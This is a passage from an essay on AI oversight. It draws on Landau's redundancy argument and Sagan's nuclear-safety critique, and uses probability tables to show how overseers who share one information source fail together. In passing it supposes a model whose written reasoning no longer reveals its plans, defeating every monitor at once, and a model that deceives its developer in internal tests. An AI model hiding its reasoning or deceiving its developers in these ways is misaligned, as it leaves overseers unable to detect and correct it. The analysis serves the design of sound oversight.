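In a passage that appears in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan attributed the officers' problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence. If he was right, replacing one operator of frontier AI with a more capable one would help less than people hope.

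### Landau's case for overlapping checks

Several organisations together might be reliable enough even if no single one is. The political scientist Martin Landau made this case in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could use other features of the plane. Landau argued that airliners are reliable because they have so many spare ways of doing the same thing.

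He thought governments should work in a similar way. An organisation with only the minimum number of parts has nothing to compare its results with, though reformers usually treat overlapping agencies as waste. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's advice to run competing strategies at the same time and keep them separate. The article applies this to the F-35 fighter, an enormous programme with no alternative to reveal its mistakes. A single national AI project would have the same weakness.

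In theory, overlapping checks can make total failure much less likely. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* gives an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, in which a car has separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. With two circuits, the brakes fail completely one time in 100, and with three, one time in 1,000.

Feedback loops can overlap in the same way. Suppose a company and a regulator each have a 0.30 chance of correcting a mistake, the figure from the simple model in the first section. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51. Together they would do slightly better than a single institution with a 0.50 chance of success.

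### Sagan's reply to Landau

Sagan answered this view in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. His first reason was that an extra safeguard can add a new way for all the safeguards to fail together, known as common-mode failure. He gave the example of aircraft engines, assuming that each engine has a 10% chance of failing (an invented figure) and that 40% of failures also destroy the other engines, perhaps by starting a fire. A plane with one engine then crashes 10% of the time. A second engine lowers the figure to 8.2%, but a third raises it to 11.5%, because the added danger of fire outweighs the benefit of another spare.

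A second problem is that people are less careful when they know someone else is also checking. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody checked what the missiles were, because everybody assumed someone else would. The plane stood on runways for more than 24 hours without the usual armed guards.

The same could happen with AI evaluators. If one evaluator working alone would catch half of a model's serious faults, two equally careful ones would catch 75%. But if each relaxed and caught only a quarter, together they would catch about 44%, fewer than the single evaluator.

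Sagan's third problem is that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in the booster from working. Four managers at the booster's manufacturer had supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold stiffened both seals. Other researchers put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's gradual acceptance of risk, but Sagan's explanation fits the managers' own accounts of why they agreed to launch. An AI company that trusts its monitoring might similarly let an agent do things it would otherwise forbid.

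*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) agreed that guards affect each other's work and that planners can't treat them as independent backups. But a larger force also makes some useful rules possible, such as requiring two people to be present for any dangerous task. This suggests a way to get the benefits Landau described without all the problems Sagan described. Each overseer of an AI model could have its own named duty and publish its own findings. A government could also plant known faults in test models to see which overseers were still checking.

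### Many overseers and one source of information

The two-loop calculation also assumes that the company and the regulator miss different mistakes. Suppose instead that both depend on the company's safety team to disclose faults. The team discloses 30% of them, and the managers or the regulator would correct any fault they heard about. Each loop still has a 30% chance of correcting a given fault, but the two together also have only a 30% chance, because the managers and the regulator hear about the same faults.

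Most real cases would fall in between. In the first section's example, the chance that someone notices a mistake and the news reaches a person with power is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The chance that this person acts and the fix works is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. If overseers share the first two stages but act separately afterwards, extra overseers help a little:

| Number of overseers | Fully independent | Share noticing and reporting | One disclosure decides everything |
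|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **2** | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| **3** | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| **5** | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

If all overseers rely on the same reporting, the chance of correction can't rise above 0.54, however many overseers a government adds. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA report, describes the same kind of limit in machines. Better reporting would help more than extra overseers. If the chance that news gets through rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of correction with two overseers would be 0.65.

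Frontier AI has many potential overseers, but they would rely on few sources of information. Most of the official inquiries into the Hugging Face attack relied on OpenAI's admission. An international agency that read the same company reports would add little to the chance of noticing the next attack. Overseers gain more from evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as a victim's network logs, a cloud company's records or an employee's confidential report. Most of these sources wouldn't reveal that a model had deceived its developer in an internal test, so evaluators inside the company would still be useful.

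But more reports don't automatically help. Morone and Woodhouse explain that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received thousands of reports of minor faults a year, and the Davis-Besse warning got lost among them before the Three Mile Island accident. An AI regulator would need enough skilled staff to pick out the few reports that mattered.

Overseers can rely on the same method as well as the same source. A company, an outside evaluator and a regulator might all check a model by reading its written reasoning. If a new model's reasoning no longer reveals what it is planning, all three checks fail together. They can also fail together if they all use one developer's AI to read records that are too long for people. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, although models trained in similar ways may have similar faults.

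Even fully independent overseers can't do much about mistakes that quickly become irreversible. If half of each loop's successful fixes arrive too late, its chance of a useful correction is 0.15. Two loops raise that chance to about 0.28 and three to 0.39, so most of these mistakes would still do permanent harm. Limits on what a model can access are more useful for these mistakes because they can work before anyone has noticed a problem.
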